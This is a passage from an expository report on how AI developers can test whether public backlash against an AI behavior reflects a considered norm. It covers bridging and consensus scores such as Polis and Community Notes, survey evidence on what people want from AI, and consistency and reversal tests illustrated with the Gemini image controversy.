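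At a rate of 1.2 percent, a random sample of 1,000 people would include about 12 victims, too few to analyze. The developer has to recruit more victims separately, for example through its complaint records or a victims' organization, and report their answers as a separate group.

### Multiplying the groups' agreement

Once it has the groups, the developer needs a number that is high only when all of them agree. The best-known one comes from Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. Polis doesn't ask who has what at stake. As *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explains, the software uses the votes to place participants on a two-dimensional map and then groups those who are close together. It then calculates each statement's group-informed consensus, also called group-aware consensus:

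C = the product, over all groups, of (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2)

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 prevent a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. A group with no votes gets 1/2, and a group in which all three voters agree gets 4/5 instead of 1.

The formula works equally well for groups that the developer has defined itself. Suppose it asks 100 people in each of three stakes groups about two possible objections to the assistant:

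| Objection | Harmed | Uninvolved | Dependent on reminders | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to bring up old conversations unasked | 90 | 80 | 30 | 66.7 | 0.215 |
| It is wrong to keep a record that users can't read | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0.271 |

The first product is 91/102 × 81/102 × 31/102, and the second is 66/102 × 66/102 × 66/102. The first objection has the higher average, but the second has the higher product because the people who depend on reminders share it.

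The Polis software has identified such agreement between people with opposed interests. In 2015, vTaiwan used it for a consultation on whether Uber should operate legally in Taiwan, and invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers. The software sorted 1,238 participants into a group that favored Uber and a group that opposed it. Both groups strongly supported compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Agreement also depended on how a statement was worded. Uber's opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi service could improve. A developer should therefore test several wordings of an objection before concluding that groups with different stakes don't agree on it.

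*Community by Design* (2025) says that the Polis product captures "a crucial goal" but is "largely ad hoc". Agreement of 95, 95 and 31 percent gives a product of 0.28, slightly more than the 0.27 for 65 percent in each of three groups, even though more than two thirds of one group don't agree. The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows, so scores from surveys with different numbers of groups aren't comparable. Agreement of 65 percent in every group gives 0.42 with two groups and 0.12 with five. Taking the cube root for three groups, or the fifth root for five, makes the scores comparable. The two objections in the table then score 0.60 and 0.65.

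The simplest safeguard is to report the lowest group's figure next to the product. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses this figure alone as its bridging score for two groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), about a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, also describes ranking statements by the lowest figure. In the table, this figure shows that the first objection lacks a majority among people who depend on reminders. But it can be the least reliable figure, because it often comes from a small group. With 30 respondents, a result of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 17 points.

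### The Community Notes model

X, formerly Twitter, uses a different method for Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write for misleading posts. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful. The software has to work out those points of view from the ratings, and it does so by predicting each one:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

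A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The mean μ applies to all ratings. The rater term i(u) is high for people who rate most notes helpful, and the note term i(n) is high for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint. The viewpoint factors f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a line. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

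Suppose μ is 0.5, all rater terms are zero, and the raters form two camps with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1. If everyone rates a note 1 (helpful), the model fits the ratings with a note term i(n) of 0.5 and a note viewpoint factor f(n) of zero. If everyone in the first camp rates it 1 and everyone in the second rates it 0, then 0.5 + i(n) + f(n) = 1 and 0.5 + i(n) − f(n) = 0, so i(n) is zero and f(n) is 0.5. The result is the same even if 90 of the 100 raters belong to the first camp, which gives the note an average rating of 0.9, so one side cannot raise the note term much by outnumbering the other.

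If only the first camp has rated the note, many combinations fit equally well, since i(n) and f(n) only have to add up to 0.5. The model uses the combination with the lowest total penalty, which is based on the squares of the values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for the rater and note terms and 0.03 for the viewpoint factors. The penalty is therefore lowest when the viewpoint factor is five times as large as the note term, or about 0.42 and 0.08. This means the model attributes most of the praise to shared viewpoint until the other camp has confirmed it. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) makes the same point about finished ratings, where a high note term with a small viewpoint factor best explains a note that people of different viewpoints all like.

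X labels a note helpful if its note term is at least 0.40, and not helpful if it is −0.08 or less. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm under the program's original name, already used these thresholds. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), X has since added models for particular topics and groups of raters, a minimum for net helpful ratings, and a rule that excludes notes whose viewpoint factor is 0.5 or more in either direction. X also began piloting a new way to combine scores in November 2025 after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). The system still uses the basic equation, and every model still places people on a single line.

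Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by fitting the model to 212.9 million ratings from June 2026. They found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also didn't divide people on the second line, but 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. A one-line model scores the divisive notes as merely less helpful and doesn't show that people at one end of the second line like them. Some of these notes may be worse, and the researchers leave open whether X should publish them.

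An objection to an AI system can get a low bridging score because few people care about it, or because it divides them in a way nobody thought to measure, such as by whether they trust technology companies. The bridging model also needs many ratings from each person to estimate a viewpoint, and the viewpoints it finds are mainly political. It would suit a developer that regularly surveys the same people about dozens of behaviors. For a single backlash, groups defined in advance by their stakes are easier to use and closer to what the developer wants to know.

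### What different groups want from AI systems

Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, was the first large trial of a bridging measure on AI behavior. A constitution here is a written list of principles that developers use to train a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how 1,002 Americans, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, used Polis to suggest and vote on principles. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

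Polis sorted the voters into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The average statement had a group-aware consensus of 0.64, which corresponds to 80 percent agreement in each group. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's existing constitution, which gave a cutoff of 0.723. Since neither group's agreement can exceed 100 percent, every statement above the cutoff had at least 72 percent support in each group. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points.

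This is good evidence that Americans agree on a lot when asked how a chatbot should behave, but weaker evidence that people with different stakes agree. The researchers grouped participants by voting patterns, so people who would gain and people who would lose from the same principle could be in the same group. They had also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, which probably removed many of the uninvolved. And participants didn't have to choose between conflicting principles. People who agree that an AI should be honest and respectful may still disagree about what it should do when honesty would hurt someone's feelings.

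Vagueness, which lets everyone read a statement in their own way, is probably not the main reason statements like these win agreement, though it may explain particular cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant link between a statement's ambiguity and its bridging score in four sets of Polis data.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) compares March 2024 survey responses from 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States. Respondents rated how important four reasons for adjusting an AI system's output were as criteria for choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

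| Reason | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting an ideal view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

People in both countries rated accuracy and safety highest and the promotion of ideals lowest. Women rated safety about half a point higher than men, other things being equal. Supporters of the Democrats in the US and the Greens in Germany rated all four reasons higher than other people did. Despite these differences, the average rating for safety was above 5 in both countries, so it is unlikely that safety mattered only to the people most exposed to harm.

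The survey also recorded how often people used AI, which comes closer to measuring a stake. In Germany 26.8 percent never used it, compared with 10.8 percent in the US. People who used AI more rated all four kinds of adjustment as more important, especially in Germany. Self-interest could explain this, because frequent users gain most from an accurate and safe service. They are also the ones who put up with refused requests and cautious answers, so the result is consistent with the marker as well. However, the question was about choosing a service, so it measured customers' preferences rather than norms.

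*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports that people's experience with an AI application was related to how acceptable they considered it. On average, their views of its moral qualities, such as how risky or dishonest it was, accounted for about 44 percent of this effect. Users and non-users may therefore disagree because they have different beliefs about what an application does, rather than because one group benefits from it. Asking both groups what they think the application does would help distinguish these explanations.

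The best figures on people whose livelihood is at stake come from artists. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed 378 professionals, of whom 99 percent disliked generative AI and 85 percent never used it in their work. The researchers recruited them with flyers at a convention and through artists they trusted, so the angriest artists may have been the most likely to answer. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports much more divided answers from about 250 artists. Sixty-one percent saw AI models as a threat to art workers, but 46 percent considered AI art a positive development. They split 44 to 36 percent over whether an artist should own AI-generated work in their style.

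Yet 81 percent of the same artists wanted a requirement that developers disclose which images they train on. That majority must include both artists who welcome AI art and artists who fear it, because neither group is large enough to make up 81 percent alone. Disclosure is therefore a better candidate for a considered norm than opposition to AI art itself. Completing the test would require asking the same question of people who use image generators and of the companies that would have to keep the records.

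### When only a few people are harmed

A wrong done to a few people may be felt only by them, so a justified objection may find no support outside the group it comes from. Everything so far assumes that it will. Suppose an AI behavior seriously harms 2 percent of people, who all object, while nobody else sees a problem. If the victims are spread evenly over two opinion groups, 98 percent of each group will agree with the statement "This behavior is fine." The statement's group-aware consensus is then 0.96, equal to the highest score of any statement in the Collective Constitutional AI trial.

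*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes that trial for involving a kind of majority rule. The product formula does protect a dissenting minority that is large and distinctive enough to form its own opinion group, but not people who vote like their neighbors on everything except the issue that hurt them.

Giving the victims their own stakes group lowers the score for "This behavior is fine" to near zero, but "This behavior is wrong" also scores near zero because the other groups still don't agree with it. If the developer changes its system only when every group supports an objection, the behavior continues. A consensus rule therefore favors whatever the developer has already done, even though nobody had to agree to it in advance.

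Community Notes has a similar weakness. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design*, analyzed 1.9 million notes and found that X's algorithm selects notes with support from both political sides. Because it selects notes this way, it systematically leaves polarizing content without them, including content about recent elections in the US, Britain, France and Germany. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adds that bridging methods typically lack theoretical guarantees that minority views will appear among the statements they select.

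Some complaints never become a backlash. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined AI-made nude images and videos on the forum 4chan and found that 53 percent of the images and 60 percent of the videos showed people who weren't celebrities. Each celebrity appeared many times, while the rest of the material was spread across so many people that no single case attracted public attention. A developer that waits for a backlash before applying the markers would never consider these people.

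The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a reason not to decide such cases by the number of people on each side. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. His test compares individuals' objections, so small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh a severe burden on one. On this view, saving 20 million users the few seconds it takes to answer a permission request cannot justify exposing one user's illness to her employer. The size and number of the groups then matter less than how serious the worst-off person's complaint is.

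### Asking bystanders who know what happened

People who aren't involved may fail to object only because they don't know what happened to the victims. A developer can still treat agreement across groups as a sign of a considered norm if it tells uninvolved respondents about the victims' situation before asking for their judgment. Adam Smith proposed in 1759 that people judge conduct by imagining how an impartial and well-informed spectator would see it, and respondents who have learned about the victims' situation can play roughly that part.

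The developer randomly divides the uninvolved people into two groups. One reads only the neutral description of the behavior. The other also reads what happened to several victims, in words the victims have approved, and an equally detailed account from people who would suffer from a change. If 22 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second call the behavior wrong, the complaint makes sense to people with nothing to gain from it, and most of those who object in the second group hadn't known enough to do so before reading the accounts. If the figures are 22 and 24 percent, the victims' story doesn't persuade bystanders, but this doesn't show that the victims are wrong.

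Bystanders can remain unmoved for bad reasons. They may be prejudiced against the people affected, for instance if most of the victims are sex workers or belong to an unpopular religion. They may also be unable to imagine the harm. In experiments published in 2011 by Loran Nordgren and colleagues, people who had just been excluded from a ball-tossing game gave higher estimates of the pain of social rejection than people who had not. Someone who has never been humiliated in a particular way may not learn much about it from reading a paragraph. Huang and colleagues observe in a footnote that people who suffer disproportionate harm are well placed to recognize it.

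The method can also make bystanders object too much. People respond strongly to one identified victim, and a vivid account could turn them against a behavior that harms almost nobody and helps many. The account from the other side is meant to counter this, but the people who benefit may have less dramatic stories, for example if a thousand of them each save ten minutes a week. Finally, the developer may not find any victims to ask, because some don't know that anything happened to them and others won't describe it to the company responsible.

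When a harm falls on a few people, agreement across groups is evidence for a considered norm, but its absence is hardly evidence against one. In these cases, the developer should examine the complaint itself, including what happened, how bad it was, and whether the people who dismiss it would accept the same treatment.

In the opposite case, where only uninvolved people object, the developer should find out whether they still object after hearing from users. For example, non-users may think that an AI companion degrades its users, while the users say it helps them. The non-users could be right, since people don't always notice what harms them. But they know the least about the companion and would lose nothing if it disappeared.

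### Groups that read the same coverage

Agreement between groups with different interests is more convincing when their information comes from independent sources. Three strangers who describe the same car probably saw it, unless they all read the description in the same newspaper. In the week of a backlash, the groups may likewise share a source, in which case their agreement adds little to what that source reported.

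Suppose there is no considered norm against the assistant's memory, but there is a 30 percent chance that a majority of any one group will object anyway. If the groups err independently, all three will object in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, of cases. If they object only because they have all read the same false story, for example that the assistant shows one user's secrets to another, all three will object in 30 percent of cases. Adding a fourth group that has read the story would not lower that figure. Similarly, *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty* (2023) multiplies the members' chances of accepting a proposal only when it assumes they are independent, and otherwise requires a model of how they depend on each other.

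When groups share a source, the Polis product still correctly describes how much they agree, but it would be a mistake to treat each group as separate confirmation. *Community by Design* describes a voting method that allows for this. It gives larger groups more weight, but only in proportion to the square root of their size, because their members' errors tend to be correlated. A group a hundred times as large therefore gets ten times the weight. Similarly, a developer whose four stakes groups all follow the same technology news should not count their agreement as four independent confirmations.

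The best way to check agreement between groups with different stakes is to compare only the members who haven't seen the coverage. In the invented survey described earlier, 50 percent of users and 60 percent of non-users who had heard of the incident objected, which looks like near agreement. Among people who hadn't heard of it and knew only the neutral description, the figures were 20 and 40 percent, so the coverage may have produced most of the apparent agreement. If both of these figures had been above 50 percent, the coverage could not have been the reason the groups agreed.

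Late in a backlash, almost everyone may have seen the story. The developer can then correct the most common false belief in every group and check whether the groups still agree, or repeat the survey in a country where the story got little attention. It can also ask people why they object. If harmed users mention embarrassment, people who depend on reminders mention control over their own records, and none of the three groups repeats the phrase from the headlines, a single article is unlikely to have persuaded them all.

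Political cues can make groups agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to the behavior. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) attributes limits on that benefit to "overt political signalling" in its full title, and cites research in which Community Notes contributors rated notes by their own political side as more helpful. A survey about an AI behavior should therefore not mention which politicians have condemned it or how many people in the other groups have.

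## Consistency with earlier stated principles

The fourth marker, consistency with prior principles, is present if someone who knew people's earlier statements, but nothing about the backlash, could have predicted the objection. Its main advantage is that news coverage of the backlash can't have influenced those earlier statements, whereas it can influence what people say at the time, how long they keep saying it, and whether groups with different interests agree.

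Ideally, the earlier statements of principle come from the same people who now object. A developer rarely has these, so it usually relies on a comparable sample, such as an earlier survey of adults in the same country. Such a sample can show that a standard was common before the backlash, but not that the people objecting held it.

### Where to find earlier principles

Old surveys are the most direct source for the public's earlier principles, but people agree to general statements very easily. In 1960, the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg reported that more than nine in ten people in two American cities endorsed basic principles of majority rule and minority rights, but divided almost evenly over several concrete applications. People also don't always remember which side of a principle they took. In an experiment published in 2012, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly reversed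 two of the moral statements people had just rated on a questionnaire. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. A single survey answer is therefore weak evidence of a principle, and the same answer in several surveys is much better.

Laws and professional codes have the advantage of known dates and detailed terms. A doctor's duty of confidentiality, for example, comes with rules about when the doctor may break it. But a code records what a profession expects of its members, and a law may reflect lobbying or the concerns of an earlier generation. Neither is good evidence of what the public thinks unless surveys show that people know the rule and support it.

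Public consultations on AI behavior are closer to the subject. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's Model Spec, which sets out the behavior it intends for its models, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. The participants didn't read the Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot on subjects where people disagree about the best answer, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Spec.

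People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent may overstate how well the Spec itself fits public opinion, because the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which OpenAI concedes probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

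OpenAI divided the changes people seemed to want into changes of principle and clarifications, where the Spec already meant what people wanted but was loosely worded. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a vendor's summary, lists some of the outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, as long as the content doesn't exploit characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate people. Many participants also favored more political content tailored to its readers, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change to do more work on safeguards first.

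If people later protested that a chatbot had refused to write a speech attacking a politician, these rankings would be useful evidence of what people wanted beforehand. However, participants only ranked answers. Researchers and a reasoning model inferred rules from the rankings, and OpenAI didn't ask participants whether they agreed with those rules. Participants also judged each behavior in isolation, without weighing, for example, erotica against the safety of children. Users can also fairly complain that a developer broke its own published rules, even if the public never endorsed them, but they need to cite the right version, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document.

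The same participants had also rated and written criteria for a good answer to each request, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these criteria predicted later judgments. In the test, 685 of the original participants and 297 new people ranked three answers to each of a set of requests, including rewritten answers that nobody had seen. When one answer met the crowd's criteria better than another, people preferred it a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. It came out ahead in the average of everyone's rankings about 75 percent of the time.

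The criteria predicted the newcomers' choices about as well as they predicted the choices of the people who wrote them, which supports using a comparable sample. But the criteria were specific to each request. For a question about basic income, for example, one criterion was not to imply that poor people are lazy. A broad principle such as fairness would probably predict less. Earlier statements also seem to predict a crowd's overall view much better than they predict one person's objection.

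### Deriving a prediction and comparing it with the objection

Someone who has read the complaints can nearly always find an old principle that fits them. The developer should therefore have someone who hasn't followed the backlash make the prediction. This person first copies the principle word for word from data collected before the incident, then writes down what it implies for the new behavior and which changes would make that behavior acceptable. The developer compares the prediction with the complaints only after these steps are finished.

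Under a principle from Meta's 2023 forum, chatbots may use past conversations only if users know this and can see and delete their history. This implies that people will object to the assistant that brings up old conversations if the developer hid the feature or gave them no way to delete the record. If the developer did neither, the principle implies that most people will accept the feature, so a backlash would need another explanation, such as a standard about who else can see the screen.

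A developer with a panel can compare the same people's answers over time. For example, it could ask 1,000 people whether the assistant's behavior is wrong, then compare their answers with what they said a year ago about whether someone who has heard something private should check before bringing it up again.

| | Object now | Don't object now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the principle a year ago | 240 | 360 | 600 |
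| Didn't endorse it | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Three quarters of the 320 objectors had endorsed the principle. That share overstates their consistency, because 60 percent of the whole panel had endorsed it, so about 192 of the objectors would have done so even if the two answers were unrelated. Comparing the two rows is more informative. Of the people who endorsed the principle, 40 percent object, compared with 20 percent of the others, a difference of 20 points with a margin of error of about 5.5. Endorsing the principle is clearly related to objecting. Yet most people who endorsed it don't apply it to the assistant, perhaps because they think a machine's memory differs from a friend's, or because they can switch it off.

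### Contextual integrity

Working out what a principle implies for a new technology is the hardest step. For complaints about personal information, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a systematic way to do it, which she called contextual integrity. On her theory, people don't want to keep information secret so much as to have it move in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it. Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols (2024), in *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence?*, describe four elements that determine whether a movement of information is appropriate:

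- the context, such as a hospital, a workplace or a family home
- the actors who send and receive the information
- the attributes, meaning the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as confidentiality or informed consent

To predict whether someone will object to a new practice, one describes it and the established practice in these terms and looks for what changed. Suppose a woman at home tells an assistant about her divorce, expecting only the assistant to use what she said. If it mentions the divorce while she is sharing her screen at work, the type of information is the same, but the context has changed and her colleagues have become recipients. The theory implies that she will object, but that she probably won't mind if the assistant mentions the divorce the next evening while helping her with a form from her lawyer.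 For Nissenbaum, a break with established practice counts against the new one but doesn't settle the matter, because the new practice may serve the purposes of the setting better.

Before launching a product, a developer can find out which flows of information people accept. In 2018, Noah Apthorpe and colleagues reported on a survey that asked 1,731 Americans about 3,840 ways smart home devices might share information. The answers provide a record of norms at the time, which can be compared with later complaints about a doorbell or a speaker.

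Oomen and colleagues used contextual integrity to analyze public reactions to seven AI systems. They scored how positive 184,637 Facebook and Reddit posts were on a scale from −1 to 1. As they expected, posts were more negative when a system's owners hadn't asked for consent, but only by 0.03. The comparison is also lopsided, because the cases without consent supplied about 3 percent of the posts, and most of those concerned one company, Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces. A positive score also doesn't necessarily mean people approved of the system. Posts about an algorithm that the exam regulator Ofqual used to set British students' grades in 2020 were among the most positive, largely because people were celebrating its withdrawal.

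Their reading of 70 news articles and 11 press releases and interviews is more informative. Apple's customers accepted that Siri, its voice assistant, processed their speech. The outcry came in 2019, when a whistleblower revealed that human contractors listened to some recordings, so the recipient had changed. Clearview had collected billions of photos from social media and other websites without consent and used them in police work. The makers of a documentary about the late chef Anthony Bourdain used an AI copy of his voice for about 50 seconds. The director claimed to have the estate's permission, but people objected that Bourdain himself could not consent and that nobody had told the audience. IBM's Watson and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which won games, used no personal information and mostly attracted admiration.

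Oomen and colleagues conclude that people usually object less to the technology than to a lack of transparency, consent or influence over it, which fits the idea that people are applying standards they already had. But the researchers knew how the public had reacted before they analyzed the cases, so they were explaining the reactions rather than predicting them. They also found it unclear whether Ofqual's algorithm had broken any transmission principle, and suggested expanding the framework to cover the choice of data, but a framework that can be expanded after the event can be made to fit any backlash.

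### Five moral qualities

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tested whether five qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) could predict how acceptable people find 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each of 589 Americans saw 12 of the 100 items, ticked the qualities that applied to each, and rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

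The researchers predicted each item's average from a formula fitted to the other 99. The predictions accounted for 91.4 percent of the variation between items, but the figure fell to 69.6 percent when the formula included only risk and benefit. People evidently care about dishonesty, for example, even when they see little risk. For 40 personal uses of AI, the formula was:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04R + 2.72B − 1.16D − 1.59U − 0.11A

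Each letter is the share of people who ticked that quality, in the order listed above. Suppose 60 percent call the assistant's memory risky, 50 percent beneficial, 30 percent dishonest and 30 percent unnatural, and 10 percent think it reduces accountability. The predicted rating is 3.8, just below the neutral 4. If people then learn the developer had hidden the feature, and 80 percent call it dishonest, the predicted rating drops to 3.2.

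The 91.4 percent figure is probably too high, because people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability in the same session. Someone who dislikes a use of AI may tick every bad quality for that reason alone. To rule this out, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ticks of people who found an item acceptable with those of people who didn't, giving both sides equal weight. The qualities then accounted for 46.6 percent of the variation, which is still a large share.

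The formula also misses some cases by a wide margin. For an organization that shuts down a system claiming to be conscious and asking to continue existing, the version for treatments of AI gives about 4.3, but the actual average was 5.2. People may have been applying a further standard in that case, such as that humans may always switch a machine off.

None of this shows that individual objectors are consistent. Differences between the items accounted for 36.7 percent of the variation in individual ratings, so a developer can use the formula to predict that a behavior will be unpopular, but not who will object. To apply the marker, the developer would ask one sample of people before launch to tick the qualities that apply to the behavior, then compare the formula's prediction with a different sample's objections after launch.

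### The reversal test

If people object because of a principle, they should object whichever side the behavior favors. In a reversal test, the developer describes the same behavior to the objectors with the sides switched and sees whether they still complain. Google's Gemini chatbot is a good case for this test because its critics cited general principles and many of them had a political side.

In February 2024, Google launched a Gemini feature that made images of people. Users soon posted pictures in which Gemini had drawn Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943, and women as popes. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people while fulfilling similar requests for other groups. Google suspended the feature on February 22, about three weeks after the launch. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the next day that Google had tuned the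 system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended. The feature returned that August, at first for paying users.

Many of the most prominent critics were conservatives who accused Google of bias against white people. Others objected mainly to the false history. A reversal test has to treat these complaints separately because they rest on different principles.

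| Principle | What Gemini did | Reversed case |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of history should be accurate | Drew Black and Asian soldiers in the German army of 1943 | Draws white courtiers around a medieval emperor of Mali |
| Similar requests should get similar treatment whatever race they name | Refused some requests for white people | Refuses the same requests for Black people |

A roughly reversed case predated the Gemini backlash. In June 2023, Bloomberg reported that women appeared in only about 3 percent of the images Stable Diffusion generated for the word "judge", although 34 percent of American judges were women. Anyone who objected to Gemini because pictures should match reality had the same reason to object to Stable Diffusion. If a defender of Gemini thought variety mattered more than accuracy, she had a reason not to mind a picture of an all-white court in Mali, unless she held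 some other principle.

A person who objects to an inaccurate picture when it excludes one group, but not when it excludes another, may well be applying a consistent principle. She could believe that a picture which repeats a history of exclusion does more harm than one which reverses it. Her uneven answers to this reversal test show only that her principle isn't accuracy.

The evidence needed to settle the Gemini case seems to be missing. No published survey appears to have randomly assigned people to judge either Gemini's behavior or its reverse, and nobody seems to have checked whether the people who complained in 2024 had objected to the pictures of judges in 2023. The survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described earlier comes close to providing this evidence, since Americans rated accuracy well above promoting an ideal view of society. But they answered in March 2024, a month after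 the incident, when the coverage could have influenced them, so their answers can count as a prior principle only for later backlashes. Much of the objection to Gemini was plausibly based on accuracy, but nobody has shown how many of the critics would have applied that standard to both sides.

The test is worth running because people's own accounts of their principles can be unreliable. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative American students a generous or a strict welfare program. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the strict one, as their professed beliefs would suggest. When Cohen told them which party supported the program, both groups favored it if their own party did, even when it conflicted with those beliefs. The students denied that their party had influenced them, though they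 thought it would influence other people. The effect isn't inevitable, since John Bullock found in 2011 that when people read a reasonably full description of a policy, its content affected their opinions at least as much as party cues did.

The two versions of the Gemini case should go to different people. In a 2009 paper, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues described a dilemma about sacrificing one man to save many others. Liberals were more willing to accept the sacrifice when the man had a stereotypically white name than when he had a stereotypically Black one. But those who saw both versions in turn answered the second in line with the first. Someone who judges both versions of the Gemini case will probably notice the switch and do the same, which would hide the bias the test is meant to find.

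### Showing people the conflict

A person's objection may contradict a principle she stated earlier. The developer can't tell from the contradiction alone which of the two she would stand by, but it can show her the conflict and see which one she gives up. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used this method with choices between lotteries for prizes of up to $30.

The researchers began by asking participants which of several rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was transitivity, which means that someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Adopting a rule had consequences, because it might be applied automatically to a choice that determined the participant's payment. Participants then faced choices in which they were likely to break the rules. Finally, the researchers showed them any conflicts between their choices and the rules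 they had adopted. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do some of each, or leave the conflict alone.

On average, about 85 percent of participants wanted each rule, but they broke the rules about as often as those who hadn't wanted them. When they saw a conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases and renounced the rule in 13 percent. In just over a third, they left the conflict as it was. To check that participants weren't agreeing to anything that sounded official, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered absurd opposites of the rules, such as preferring C to A after choosing A over B and B over C. Participants adopted these only about 10 percent of the time and were much more likely to renounce them later than the original rules.

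A developer can copy this design, including its absurd rules. Suppose a user said last year that an assistant should make full use of whatever people tell it, and she now objects that it brought up her divorce. The interviewer shows her both statements without suggesting that either is mistaken. If she withdraws the objection, it was probably a momentary reaction. If she withdraws the earlier principle, or limits it to matters that aren't private, the objection stands and the principle was too broad. The experiment also gives a reason not to dismiss people for a conflict they haven't noticed, since participants who sincerely wanted a rule broke it as often as the other participants.

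People may be less willing to give up a moral judgment than a choice between lotteries. Haidt's students, for instance, kept condemning the siblings after abandoning their reasons. People may also revise an answer because they think they ought to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that such experiments all involve some "education" or "preaching". In a shorter online version, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants who scored lower on a reasoning test were more likely to change their choices to follow the rule. They may have recognized their mistake or deferred to a rule that looked authoritative.

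### Principles that are too vague or don't exist yet

The principle "AI should treat people with respect" could justify a backlash against an assistant that remembers too much, one that forgets what users told it, or one that keeps asking for permission. Because it fits all these complaints, it is no evidence that any of them expresses a considered norm. The developer can check for this problem by giving the principle to several people who don't know about the backlash, along with a list of behaviors that includes the one people are complaining about and its opposite. If they can't agree on which behaviors the principle forbids, the developer should look for a more specific principle. A narrow principle that forbids the behavior and permits its opposite is much better evidence, even if fewer people have endorsed it.

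Some AI behaviors are so new that nobody had a principle about them. Before software could imitate a dead person's voice, few people had any reason to decide who may consent to it. The developer can look for the closest familiar equivalent, but there may be several. An assistant with a long memory resembles a friend, a secretary and a diary. People expect a friend to remember their troubles and a secretary to keep them confidential, but they reread a diary only when they choose to. When reasonable analogies lead to different predictions, this marker is unavailable. Its absence shouldn't count against the objectors, because they had no opportunity to state a principle in advance.

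### Learning or rationalization

A conflict with an earlier principle may also mean that the principle was wrong, since Rawls's reflective equilibrium allows people to revise either the principle or the judgment. Nelson Goodman had said much the same about the rules of logic in 1955. The philosopher Norman Daniels later distinguished a narrow version, in which people only make their own judgments and principles agree, from a wide one, in which they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. The narrow version makes it easy to end up with prejudices that are consistent with each other.

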